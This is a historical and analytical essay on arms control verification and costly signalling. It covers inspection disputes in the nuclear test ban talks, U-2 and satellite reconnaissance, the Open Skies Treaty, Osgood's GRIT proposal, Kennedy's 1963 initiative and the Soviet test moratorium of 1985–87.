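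In Coe and Vaynman's model, the state monitoring its rival knows how much access would weaken that rival. Real governments seldom know this, and they can't easily tell whether a rival is refusing access to protect a weak army or a secret arsenal. A state without a deal also has no reason to open up in the model, since openness could only weaken it. A government that opens a test site first must either expect to lose little or have some motive that the model leaves out.

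### Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War

Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's clearest example of a misread refusal. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. The security office that had concealed the programmes also guarded Saddam, and his palaces were large enough to hide weapons. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman even argue that the 2003 war would not have happened without this trade-off between transparency and security. That is harder to establish, because it assumes that proof of disarmament would have satisfied Washington.

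Between the world wars, the naval powers limited battleships without inspectors. The ships took years to build, mostly in the open, and spies could count them. The same governments failed to limit armies or air forces, partly because conscripts, civilian aircraft and factories could quickly be put to military use. France wanted inspections, but the British Admiralty warned that they might reveal dangerously low stocks of war material. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". British ministers worried about an ally as well as their enemies, because France might stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. Sergei Khrushchev attributed a similar fear to his father, but cabinet papers document the British one.

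Coe and Vaynman's online appendix covers the Cold War, using American documents and Soviet memoirs. In 1951 the CIA tried to work out which side would learn more from mutual inspection. It expected the Soviet Union to gain heavily in atomic research, but thought the United States would gain more from general information because Soviet society was so closed. According to a 1963 US government paper, Soviet leaders mainly feared that inspection would reveal targets for an attack on their forces. They did accept inspectors in Antarctica in 1959, where they had no military secrets.

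The propaganda view and the cost view can both be right about the same proposal. American officials also had secrets to protect. In 1964 they publicly proposed inspections to verify a freeze on missiles and bombers, although one senior official said the idea was hardly more acceptable to the Americans than to the Russians. Because Washington expected the Soviets to refuse, it did not have to worry much about Soviet inspectors in American factories.

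Negotiators could sometimes limit what inspections exposed. In the early 1980s the United States demanded inspections anywhere and at any time to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles. Officials nicknamed this the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have opened even a breakfast cereal plant to Soviet inspectors. The 1987 treaty instead let American inspectors scan missiles leaving one Soviet factory, using equipment that could distinguish the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25 without opening the canister. Soviet leaders had also changed their view of how dangerous inspections were. When Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev objected in 1986 that inspectors in Europe would "see all that shame", meaning the disorder in Soviet divisions, the Politburo overruled him.

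Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three settings account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure measures the size of the cases, but the trade-off may have caused much less of the spending. The evidence on the Soviet Union before the 1980s is also fairly thin, because it comes largely from public statements and American guesses.

### Three inspections or seven

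From 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests. Because instruments abroad could not identify every small underground test, the Western governments wanted to send inspectors to the sites of some suspicious events. According to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*, in 1960 the United States suggested 20 inspections a year and the Soviet Union proposed three. Moscow withdrew its offer in November 1961, saying the West wanted to send in spies. It again offered two or three at the end of 1962, and by February 1963 the United States had lowered its proposal to seven.

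The American figure began as a formula: Dean (1963), in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, explained that the United States wanted to inspect one in every five unidentified events. Soviet scientists counted no more than 60 such events a year on their territory, which would have meant at most 12 inspections. American scientists counted more, so Washington had asked for up to 20. In late 1962, Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, told the Soviet deputy foreign minister that new research on detection allowed a lower figure of about eight to ten.

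After the talk, the Soviet side believed that Dean had offered two to four inspections. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the men had spoken informally and without an interpreter, though Dean's aide confirmed Dean's account. Nikita Khrushchev wrote to accept the supposed offer. Kennedy (1963) corrected the number in his reply, *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, and promised any reasonable safeguard against spying on the way to a site. He added that he was not sure he fully understood why inspections were so difficult for Khrushchev.

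The following July, Khrushchev told Kennedy's envoy, Averell Harriman, that he would no longer accept even one inspection, and explained why. In *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*, Harriman reported that Khrushchev compared the American assurances to those of a cat that promises to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. When Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room, Khrushchev answered that the cat would eat the bacon as soon as the man turned his head.

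At the same meeting he revived the control posts of the 1955 Soviet plan, offering to admit Western inspectors to agreed zones in return for Soviet inspectors in the West, but he said no when Harriman asked about missile bases. A leader who mainly wanted to protect his missiles would have set roughly these limits. His suspicion also had some basis, since according to Burr and Montford, American officials had seen inspection partly as a way to open Soviet society to outside observers.

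The trade-off does less to explain the numbers. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that neither three nor seven came from a technical expert, and each was a political judgement about how much uncertainty to accept. A rough calculation supports him. Suppose one of 60 unidentified events in a year was a secret test and inspectors chose which events to visit at random. Three visits would have a 5 percent chance of finding it, seven about 12 percent and twelve 20 percent. Inspectors could improve these odds by picking the most suspicious events, and a state that tested repeatedly would run a greater risk. But seismology cannot establish that a 12 percent chance is enough and 5 percent is too little.

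Both leaders treated their figures as negotiable. Burr and Montford found that Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five inspections if the two sides could agree on how to conduct them. Khrushchev wrote in January 1963 that he thought inspection unnecessary and had offered two or three only for the sake of an agreement. It is hard to see why he would have offered three if every visit threatened a vital secret.

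Coe and Vaynman respond to explanations based on domestic politics by arguing that sceptics at home can block a treaty only because the trade-off keeps monitoring too weak to satisfy them. Without the trade-off, the two governments could adopt whatever level of monitoring the most suspicious faction demanded. This argument fits senators who worried about undetected tests, but it fits the Joint Chiefs of Staff less well. They argued in April 1963 that the United States needed to keep testing to stay ahead, and more inspectors would not have changed their minds. Vaynman has since given domestic politics a larger role. According to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), she argues in her later book that changes of leadership and social unrest can make arms control possible.

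Coe and Vaynman's theory explains the eventual result well, a treaty that left out underground tests and so needed no inspectors. The gap between three inspections and seven was probably small enough to bargain away, but Khrushchev later went from accepting three to accepting none, which suggests that he had never been comfortable with three.

### What the U-2 and satellites took without asking

By then the United States had already taken many of the photographs that Khrushchev had refused to allow in 1955. The first U-2 crossed the Soviet Union on 4 July 1956. Khrushchev knew about the flight when he toasted Eisenhower's health at an American embassy reception that day. The CIA had expected the aircraft to pass almost undetected. Soviet radar tracked it, but no Soviet fighter or missile could reach it. Sergei Khrushchev recalled that his father was reluctant even to protest, because he felt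 the Americans must be laughing at Soviet helplessness. The flights continued until a Soviet missile shot one down on 1 May 1960, and American reconnaissance satellites entered service the same year.

In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the US deputy secretary of defence, announced publicly that American nuclear forces were far stronger than Soviet ones, so Khrushchev could no longer hide the size of his forces by refusing inspectors. If he had refused inspections only to conceal his weakness, he should then have become more willing to accept them, but he became less willing. Part of the reason may be that he still had secrets to protect. He had told Thompson that photographs showed factories and airfields, but not what the factories produced or what the planes were for.

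Coe and Vaynman credit satellites with making possible SALT I, the 1972 US–Soviet agreement that limited missile launchers. Satellites could count silos and submarines, so the negotiators limited those instead of the missiles themselves, and the agreement needed no inspectors. The failed freeze of 1964 would have covered the missiles. The comparison between the two is imperfect because American satellites had already been flying for four years by 1964, so any difference they made must have come from later improvements. Coe and Vaynman also acknowledge that the freeze would have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States, a gap it had largely closed by 1972.

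American Heritage describes the decades of satellite surveillance that followed as an unsigned acceptance of Open Skies. The surveillance was more one-sided than that description implies, at least at the start, because neither government had asked the other's permission.

### The Open Skies Treaty

When Bush revived Open Skies in May 1989, the superpowers had been photographing each other from orbit for almost 30 years, so flights would expose much less than they would have in 1955. The flights would be most useful to the smaller allies, which had no satellites. Talks in 1990 still stalled, partly because Soviet negotiators wanted to restrict the sensors and keep some areas closed. They picked up again after the failed Moscow coup of August 1991. NATO members and former Warsaw Pact states signed the treaty in Helsinki in March 1992, and it entered into force in 2002.

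The negotiators dealt with the trade-off by limiting the number of flights and what each could reveal. Each member accepted a yearly quota of flights, 42 for the United States and 42 for Russia and Belarus together. Cameras were limited to a resolution of about 30 centimetres, enough to tell a tank from a truck but much less detailed than images from the best satellites. The host could examine the sensors beforehand, put its own officers on board, and insist on supplying the aircraft. All members could obtain the pictures. In return, no host could close an area simply because it was secret.

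Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, scored the verification in 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. They gave Open Skies 36.47, above the average for treaties on high-risk weapons. They thought the political conditions of the negotiations explained this better than the danger of the weapons did. The scores depend on weights they chose, so small differences mean little.

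The United States gave notice in May 2020 that it would leave the Open Skies Treaty, and left that November. American officials complained that Russia had restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border, and had refused one over a military exercise in 2019. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said Russia also appeared to be using the pictures to choose targets in the United States and Europe. Critics of the treaty in Washington argued that American satellites already took better photographs. Some American officials now thought Russia was benefiting more from the treaty, whereas their predecessors in 1955 had expected the United States to learn more from such flights than the Soviet Union would.

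The arrangement then became unequal for Russia too, because American allies could still fly over Russia and might pass the pictures to Washington, while Russian aircraft could no longer fly over the United States. Moscow asked the remaining members to guarantee that they would not share the images, did not get that guarantee, and left in December 2021.

An unequal burden explains Russia's exit from the treaty better than it explains the American one. American satellites were already superior when the treaty took effect, yet the United States stayed in for 18 years. Its European allies, several of which had no such satellites, urged it to remain.

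## The view that a costly first step draws an answer

In Coe and Vaynman's model, a state has no reason to open up before it has a deal. The American psychologist Charles Osgood thought a first step could be worth the risk, because it might change what the rival believed and so make a deal possible.

Osgood, who taught at the University of Illinois, worked out his plan in the early 1960s and called it GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction. He modeled it on the arms race, in which one side builds a weapon without waiting for permission, the other answers with a bigger one, and both grow more afraid. Osgood (1983), in *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind*, proposed keeping this pattern of unrequested steps and answers, but using steps that lowered tension.

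Osgood blamed much of the hostility on what he called psycho-logic. People who think their own side is good conclude that the other side must be bad. They approve when their own government sends troops to a country on the enemy's border, and are outraged when the enemy does the same. Osgood did not expect reassuring words to overcome this. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), he insisted in a talk to Tocsin, a student disarmament group at Harvard, that words would be misunderstood until deeds clarified them. One of his examples was a true one-sided transparency offer. The United States could make its early warning system work in both directions to show the Soviet Union that the United States did not intend to strike first.

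### Osgood's ten rules

Osgood's 1983 list has ten rules, and four of them protect the state that moves first. It must keep enough nuclear weapons to retaliate and enough conventional forces to meet a conventional attack. It should take bigger risks only as the rival responds, and it should spread its steps across regions and activities so that it never badly weakens itself in one place. If the rival does nothing, the state carries on with steps of about the same size.

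Three more rules are meant to make an answer likely. The state must commit itself fully to lowering tension, because Osgood thought that threats and conciliatory gestures destroy each other's credibility. It should announce each step in advance as part of a declared policy. It should invite the rival to respond without dictating how, because a precise request would sound like a demand backed by a threat. Osgood also believed that reciprocating voluntarily softened an opponent's attitude more than anything else did.

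The remaining rules concern proof. The state must carry out each announced step on schedule, whether or not the rival has promised anything. It must continue for a considerable time even if the rival does not answer, which Osgood compared to steadily pounding on a nail. It should also choose steps that are as unambiguous and easy to verify as possible. Osgood hoped that early, low-risk steps would gradually make both sides less suspicious of verification.

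Bidgood, who studies US–Russian nuclear diplomacy, pointed out in a 2021 article that Osgood's later rules did much more than his original ones to protect the first mover from a rival who took advantage. The 1962 version also required that the rival not be able to predict a step before the first mover announced it, according to the Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), a magazine from the American Northwest.

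Open Skies broke the rule about carrying out a step regardless, since no aircraft would have flown without a Soviet yes.

### Why the cost matters

Osgood relied on psychology to explain why a first step might work, but probability leads to a similar conclusion. Suppose a receiver thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its rival is restrained, meaning that the rival would keep to an arms limit even if it could get away with cheating. When the rival makes an offer, the receiver should ask how many restrained states would have made it, and how many unrestrained ones:

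P(restrained, given the offer) = ap / [ap + b(1 − p)]

Here p is the receiver's estimate before the offer, a is the share of restrained states that would make the offer, and b is the share of unrestrained states that would make it too.

Some offers, such as a speech in favour of inspection, require almost no sacrifice. If 90 percent of restrained states and 80 percent of unrestrained ones would give the speech, it raises the estimated probability that a state is restrained from 20 percent to about 22 percent (0.18 divided by 0.82). An offer that requires a real sacrifice might come from only 60 percent of restrained states but just 10 percent of unrestrained ones, which would raise the estimate from 20 percent to 60 percent (0.12 divided by 0.20). The second offer is more convincing, even though fewer restrained states would make it, because very few unrestrained states would.

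If the receiver would gain as much by answering a restrained rival as it would lose by answering an unrestrained one, it should answer once it puts the chance that the rival is restrained above 50 percent. It would therefore ignore the speech and answer the painful offer, with a 40 percent chance of being wrong. These numbers are invented, and no government could estimate the real values with any confidence.

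The same arithmetic applies to Osgood's advice to persist. Ten speeches would raise the estimate to about 45 percent if each were independent evidence. In practice they would raise it less, because a state willing to bluff in one speech would probably bluff in the next.

An expensive gesture is evidence of restraint only if it would be harder on an unrestrained state than on a restrained one. A state that never planned to attack loses little by scrapping tanks that are useful mainly for attack. Opening a test site is awkward for an honest government but disastrous for one that is cheating there. A military parade might cost as much as either, but it would not be evidence of restraint.

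The political scientist Andrew Kydd developed this idea for states that want to reassure each other. In his account, a reassuring gesture has to be large enough that a state planning to exploit its rival would rather not make it, but small enough that a well-meaning state can risk it even though it doesn't trust its rival either. This is a problem for GRIT, because a bluffer can also take a step that is safe for everybody.

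In *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, Bidgood and Revill (2026) study the American renunciation of biological weapons in 1969, the Soviet test moratorium of 1985 and the nuclear withdrawals of 1991. They lean towards first steps that involve sacrifice, advising a state that wants an answer to give up enough to show a genuine interest in arms control and to choose steps that are hard to reverse. They also advise acting when both sides are at a similar stage in modernising their weapons, and talking to the rival privately before any announcement to build trust and make the step look less like a propaganda stunt. Osgood had wanted the announcement to put the rival under pressure from world opinion, which could easily damage trust. Bidgood and Revill acknowledge that three cases are too few to generalise from with much confidence.

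### Four kinds of cost

In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two kinds of costly signal. A government sinks costs when it gives up something it cannot get back. It ties its hands when it gives up nothing at first but will suffer if it breaks its word, for example because voters would punish it.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that this distinction combines the question of when the sender incurs a cost with the question of whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. Separating them adds two more kinds of cost. A sender incurs installment costs in the future regardless of its conduct, as the United States does when it maintains a nuclear base abroad. It incurs reducible costs at once but recovers them by doing what it said it would. In arms control, hosting inspectors year after year would be close to an installment cost. A deposit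 returned to a state that complied would be a reducible cost, though governments seldom arrange such deposits.

Quek tested all four on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Participants read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each participant saw one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale that ended at "extremely costly". They rated how likely X was to carry out the threat on a scale from 0 to 6.

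| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Average rating at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | At once, whatever it does later | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | Later, whatever it does | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | At once, but it recovers the cost by keeping its word | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

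Threats with small sunk, tied-hands or installment costs were no more convincing than threats with no cost. Their ratings were slightly lower, but the difference could be due to chance. Participants may have thought that a sender who chose such a small cost was half-hearted. Large sunk and tied-hands costs raised the ratings, but a large installment cost was not clearly more convincing than no cost. Only reducible costs raised the ratings whether they were small or large.

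If governments react the same way, Osgood's small early steps would persuade hardly anyone. But the study tested threats, and a public that doubts a threat because it is easy to make may still welcome a friendly gesture that is just as easy. The wording also mattered. The four versions at cost 0 should have been about equally believable, yet their average ratings ran from 3.11 to 4.45, so it is safer to compare ratings within a row than between rows.

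An earlier set of games by Quek points to another problem. Players with more resolve were more likely to pay for a signal, so paying was evidence of resolve. But the receiving players gave way about equally often whether or not the sender had paid.

### Tests of reciprocity

Psychologists have also tested GRIT. In the 1970s and 1980s, Svenn Lindskold ran experiments using the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do well by cooperating but each can gain by betraying the other. The volunteers thought they were playing against another person, but the experimenter controlled that player's moves. Volunteers generally cooperated more when the supposed opponent announced cooperative moves and then made them, as Osgood recommended, than when the opponent made no such announcements. These results support Osgood's rules about announcing a step and carrying it out. They are less useful for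 judging the effect of a first step that carries real risk, since the volunteers risked very little and knew the exact payoff of each move. A government answering a rival's gesture has more at stake and cannot be sure of the outcome.

In *Three-Way Street* (1990), Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman examined whether one government's actions predicted another's. They applied time-series statistics to records of events between the United States, the Soviet Union and China over roughly four decades, with each event scored for how friendly or hostile it was. They found that governments tended to respond in kind, although each government's own past behaviour was also a strong guide to what it did next.

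That makes a friendly first step look more promising than Coe and Vaynman's model suggests. However, answering in kind includes answering hostility with hostility, and averages over many ordinary events cannot show whether a gesture that requires a large sacrifice draws a better answer than one that requires little. Two governments may also become friendlier at the same time because something else frightened them both, which is a serious possibility in the best-known case.

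### Kennedy's speech of 10 June 1963

Osgood thought governments had really tried his approach only once, between June and November 1963. He regarded other examples, such as the gradual withdrawal of American and Soviet tanks facing each other in Berlin, as isolated gestures.

Kennedy gave the graduation speech at American University in Washington on 10 June. He praised the Russians' accomplishments and asked Americans to re-examine their attitude towards the Soviet Union and the cold war. He announced that high-level talks on a test ban would soon begin in Moscow. To show good faith, he added that the United States would not test in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so", according to the State Department's note on the speech.

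The Soviet authorities let their citizens hear the speech. They stopped jamming the broadcast, and *Pravda* and *Izvestia* printed the speech, according to Russia Matters, a website on US–Russian relations. Soviet radio broadcast it several times. The Belfer Center at Harvard notes that Soviet media suggested Khrushchev's doctrine of peaceful coexistence had inspired the president.

On 15 June Khrushchev welcomed the American step and announced that he had ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. Within ten days of the speech, the two governments had agreed on a hotline, a direct crisis link between Washington and Moscow. The Soviet Union also held off testing in the atmosphere while the treaty talks went on. At the United Nations, the two sides agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. Khrushchev called these exchanges "a policy of reciprocal example", and the sociologist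 Amitai Etzioni later catalogued them in *The Kennedy Experiment*.

One awkward moment came on 21 June, when Kennedy sent a message to Macmillan, by then the British prime minister, about a second suspicious event in the Semipalatinsk area. In the same message he asked for Macmillan's comments on the mission to Moscow, which went ahead. The negotiators initialled the Limited (or Partial) Test Ban Treaty on 25 July, and the three governments signed it on 5 August.

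The best evidence that the speech mattered comes from Khrushchev. On 26 July he told Harriman that it was the best statement by any president since Roosevelt, and that he hoped Kennedy would build on it. He was talking to Kennedy's envoy the day after a diplomatic success, so some of this was probably flattery.

It is doubtful that Kennedy was following Osgood. Russia Matters reports that he drew on Osgood's ideas, and Bidgood found two listings for Osgood's 1962 book in the guide to Kennedy's papers, one of them for a copy from a man in Ann Arbor, Michigan. But presidents receive many books, so the listings don't show that Kennedy read it. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, later recalled that he had not heard of GRIT until long afterwards. According to Bundy, Kennedy had no initiatives in mind beyond the speech, whereas Osgood's rules called for a sustained and clearly announced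 policy. The events of summer 1963 can show how a rival answered a friendly gesture, but they were a weak test of Osgood's full plan.

### How much the gesture cost, and what else had changed

Kennedy gave up little by making his pledge. The United States had carried out a large series of atmospheric tests in the Pacific in 1962, so another series was less urgent. Kennedy was free to resume testing if any other state tested, and his officials kept that option open. According to a U.S. State Department list of documents, a meeting on test preparations on 18 June, eight days after the speech, still covered overseas atmospheric tests and improvements to the test site at Johnston Island. A president who fully expected to test again could have made the same pledge, so by the arithmetic of the earlier example, it should have raised Soviet confidence only a little.

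The pledge did constrain Kennedy somewhat, because he had publicly promised that the United States would not be the first to resume testing. The speech also carried some political risk because an election was due the following year. American politicians and newspapers gave it a mixed reception, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Test-Ban Talks in Moscow Agreed*.

Khrushchev may have given up just as little in his reply. Both countries were coming to rely more on missiles than on bombers, and nobody verified the halt in production. Osgood considered it a success that the two sides' steps were roughly proportional. A less generous reading is that a small gesture drew only a small response, and that something else explains the treaty.

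Part of the Soviet answer came before Kennedy's gesture. Khrushchev had already agreed to the Moscow talks when Kennedy announced them, which the *New York Times* called the "big new fact" in the speech. According to Russia Matters, the two sides also consulted informally about each of the later steps before announcing it. Interest in a test ban also predated the speech. The Hoover Institution recounts that talks begun in 1958 had come close to an agreement in 1960, but Eisenhower lost his chance of one after the U-2 was shot down.

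The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the most obvious alternative explanation. Both leaders had come close to nuclear war, and they may have wanted an agreement whatever Kennedy said in June 1963. But the crisis doesn't fully explain the timing, because Soviet propaganda on disarmament hardened between March and May 1963, several months after the crisis, and became restrained only in June. The crisis probably made both leaders more willing to deal, and the exchanges of that summer helped each see that the other was willing too. Even a gesture that risked little could do that if neither side had to trust the other very far.

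The treaty left out underground tests and so required little trust. It did hurt Khrushchev by deepening the Soviet split with China, which was determined to test. It also ended the superpowers' atmospheric tests and the fallout they produced. But according to the National Security Archive's briefing book, it made underground testing routine and so helped both superpowers keep developing weapons. For the arms race, then, the most important result of Kennedy's initiative was a limit that allowed both weapons programmes to continue.

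### Why the exchanges slowed

Osgood expected each answered step to make a larger one possible. The scholar Nicholas Wheeler, whom Bidgood cites, objects that nothing in GRIT ensures that a rival who behaves well over small matters will do so over large ones, where the temptation to take advantage is greater. A rival could answer every early step honestly while waiting for a larger one to exploit. Patell and Guest (2026) raise a similar worry in *Demonstrating Restraint* about a state that might gain an overwhelming lead through AI.

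The exchanges of 1963 never got far enough to test Wheeler's objection. They were slowing by autumn, which Etzioni, as quoted in the Clinton St. Quarterly, attributed to political pressures on Washington rather than to Soviet cheating. American officials thought public hopes for further agreements were too high. Allies, especially West Germany, were objecting increasingly bitterly, and the administration did not seem to want further accommodations as the election year approached. The Soviet government had also begun to propose its own steps. Washington would spoil the new mood if it ignored them, but answering them risked losing control of the process.

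The Belfer Center disputes that the sequence ended there. It says that Etzioni overlooked later steps under President Lyndon Johnson, and that the reciprocal measures of the period included cuts in military budgets, troops and the production of material for nuclear weapons. Those cuts would have been a greater sacrifice than a pause in testing, so they support Osgood better than anything in the summer of 1963. Still, the size of the sacrifices does not easily explain the slowdown that autumn, because the Soviet Union was by then offering more than Washington wanted to accept.

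In the summer of 1987, the Clinton St. Quarterly concluded that neither superpower's leaders would let such a process run for long unless independent groups kept pressuring them. The NRDC's seismologists had already been to Kazakhstan by then.

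## The view that the receiver's politics decides, and the Soviet test moratorium

On one view, a government's reply to a rival's gesture depends mainly on the government's aims and what it already believes about the rival, and a better offer makes little difference. The government may turn the gesture down because it doesn't want what the rival is asking for. By the autumn of 1963, American officials had more Soviet proposals than they wanted to answer, and their reluctance was not due to Soviet cheating.

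Beliefs matter because two receivers can draw different conclusions from the same act. In the earlier example, a receiver saw a 20 percent chance that its rival was restrained, and a painful offer raised that estimate to 60 percent. A more suspicious receiver, starting at 5 percent, would reach only 24 percent after the same offer and would still refuse.

Aims affect how sure the receiver needs to be. Suppose it would gain g by answering a restrained rival and lose l by answering an unrestrained one. It should answer only if:

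P(restrained) > l / (g + l)

The receiver needs to be more than 50 percent sure when g equals l, and more than 80 percent sure when g is a quarter of l. A government that values its own weapons tests highly might be worse off after stopping even if its rival honestly stopped too. In that case g is negative, and no evidence about the rival could justify accepting.

This explanation is easy to misuse, because anyone can explain a refusal afterwards by saying the receiver wanted to refuse. Supporting it requires evidence of the receiver's aims from before the offer. Declassified American papers contain some such evidence for the Soviet test moratorium of 1985–87.

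### Nineteen months without a Soviet test

Gorbachev announced the moratorium on 29 July 1985, and a Soviet diplomat sent the text to the United Nations (Safronchuk, 1985, *Implementation of General Assembly Resolution 39/60 on the Immediate Cessation and Prohibition of Nuclear-Weapon Tests*). The Soviet Union would stop all nuclear explosions from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, until 1 January 1986. It would extend the halt if the United States stopped as well.

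The first five months were therefore unconditional. An earlier version, sent in April to the Center for Defense Information, a private group, had been less clear. A retired American admiral at the center could not tell whether Moscow meant to stop testing alone or only if others did, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Ready for Moratorium on Atomic Tests*.

The United States kept testing during the Soviet moratorium. On 5 December Gorbachev wrote to Reagan that American inspectors would be welcome to resolve questions about cheating if the United States joined in. Time described the proposal as deliberately vague, but it led Reagan to suggest that experts from the two sides meet to discuss verification. By the following summer Gorbachev had extended the moratorium twice. On 18 August 1986 he extended it again, to 1 January 1987, and proposed signing a test ban at a summit before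 the end of the year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1*. The State Department repeated its refusal the same day. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

The moratorium appears to have caused Gorbachev trouble at home. The Foreign Broadcast Information Service, a US government agency that monitored foreign media, collected some of the evidence in a report of August 1986, now in the Reagan Library's *USSR* folder. General Nikolay Chervov, who spoke for the Soviet General Staff on arms control, had said that the side that kept testing went on learning while the other fell significantly behind. A commentator on Soviet television was "not very sure that our military comrades are happy about it". Gorbachev himself mentioned letters from citizens who thought the risk too great. The day after his August speech, the Central Committee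 called in senior media officials and told them how to present the decision.

Soviet officials had a reason to exaggerate the sacrifice, because a painful halt would look more generous abroad. But some of this reassurance was meant for a Soviet audience, and the American analysts concluded that Gorbachev might be under real pressure to resume testing. If he was, the moratorium was a signal that required a fairly large sacrifice. He kept renewing it for a year and a half, and Washington still did not match it.

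### Washington's reasons

The Reagan administration's most basic reason for not joining the moratorium was that it wanted to test. In a White House statement of 19 December 1985 (Reagan Library, 1985), officials argued that nuclear weapons would remain the key element of American deterrence for the foreseeable future, and that the United States had to test them to keep them reliable, safe and effective. Officials also wanted tests for Reagan's planned missile defence in space. *Reagan not ready yet* (Papers Past) reports that Reagan also said the Soviet Union was ahead in modernising its weapons, so a halt in 1985 would have come at a bad time for the United States, which thought it was behind.

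American officials also remembered how an earlier moratorium had ended in 1961. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated a ban. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 with what the White House called the most intensive test series in history, some 40 explosions within several weeks. Preparing so many tests takes time, so Soviet engineers must have started during the moratorium. The State Department told its embassies in July 1985 that Moscow had used the earlier moratorium to prepare in secret, according to a cable in the Reagan Library's *Nuclear* folder.

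This precedent was a good reason to distrust a halt that either side could end at will, but a weaker one for calling the Soviet Union a treaty-breaker. The pause of 1958–61 was not a treaty, and Eisenhower had announced at the end of 1959 that the United States considered itself free to resume testing.

The timing in 1985 was also suspicious. The same cable reported that Soviet testing had accelerated markedly, with several tests in the week before the announcement. The State Department inferred that Moscow had arranged its programme so that it would not need to test for five months. Later figures give this complaint some support. According to van der Vink and Paine, the Soviet Union carried out 61 underground explosions from 1984 to 1987, and the United States carried out 62. The Soviet total came from only about 29 months of testing, at roughly two explosions a month, compared with 1.3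 a month for the United States over the full four years. The Soviet Union therefore gave up few tests over the whole period, but it did give up the freedom to test when its designers needed a result, and it extended the halt well beyond the five months it might have prepared for.

The American embassy in Moscow saw the announcement as a public relations effort. It pointed out that the halt would begin on the anniversary of the Hiroshima bombing and a few weeks before an international conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, where the Soviet Union could present it as progress towards disarmament. *The Nuclear Test Resolution*, a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, called the move a "patently political effort" to embarrass the United States. The embassy was probably right about the publicity, but the Soviet Union did stop testing.

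The administration also cited the difficulty of detecting cheating, and it was partly right. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties*, a 1988 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, concluded in its *Executive Summary* that monitoring tests of about 1 to 10 kilotons would require both seismic stations inside the Soviet Union and rules about large industrial blasts. Nobody had convincingly shown that they could identify a deliberately muffled Soviet test below 1 or 2 kilotons. A complete halt would therefore have left room for some very small secret tests.

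But Reagan had decided against a complete test ban three years before the moratorium, and only partly because of verification. On 10 August 1982 he signed National Security Decision Directive 51 (Reagan Library, folder *CHRON August 1985 (4)*), which called testing "indispensable to a credible nuclear deterrent" and ruled out both a treaty banning all nuclear tests and further talks about one. He mentioned doubts about monitoring, but added that a ban might favour the Soviet Union "even assuming Soviet compliance". In the notation above, his g was negative. Coe and Vaynman argue that sceptics can block a deal only because monitoring is too weak to reassure them, but better monitoring would not have removed Reagan's objection, which applied even if the Soviet Union complied.

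Reagan kept a test ban as a long-term objective, to follow deep arms cuts, better verification and more confidence-building measures, once deterrence mattered less. By December 1985 the White House had added greater balance in conventional forces to these conditions. Perfect seismology would have met only the condition on verification.

American officials disagreed about testing. In August 1985 Sven Kraemer of the National Security Council staff and a colleague described the disputes between departments over it as among the most heated in the administration's arms control work. When reporters took Reagan's remarks on 5 August to mean that he was willing to enter a permanent moratorium, his staff issued guidance that he was not proposing anything new. A draft letter in the same Reagan Library folder, from Secretary of State George Shultz to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze,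 proposed that the two governments announce talks on a limit well below 150 kilotons if visits to each other's test sites led to better monitoring. The draft was not policy, but it suggests that some American officials would have accepted a tighter limit on testing, though not an end to it.

### The invitation to Nevada

On the day Gorbachev announced his moratorium, the White House invited Soviet experts to the Nevada test site to measure the yield of an American test, with any instruments they thought necessary. The White House statement, in the Reagan Library (1985), called the invitation unconditional and unilateral. It became the public alternative to the moratorium, but officials had been working on it before Gorbachev's announcement. In September 1984 Reagan had proposed mutual visits to test sites, and in June 1985 the departments were arguing over the new version.

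The invitation fits the definition of a one-sided transparency offer better than the moratorium does, since Washington proposed to show its rival something without asking to see anything in return. The Joint Chiefs of Staff disliked this and said in a memorandum of 21 June that they wanted reciprocity and prior agreement on equipment. They warned that if the Soviets accepted, the United States might have to bar some Soviet instruments to protect secrets, and Moscow could then accuse it of bad faith. They also worried that Soviet experts might measure the test and announce that the visit had only confirmed their readings from distant seismometers. That would have weakened the American case that distant seismometers were inadequate.

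Moscow did not accept the invitation either. Its experts would have attended an American explosion while Gorbachev was asking the United States to stop testing. In his August 1986 speech, he complained that the Americans had tested ostentatiously and then invited the Soviet side to see how they did it.

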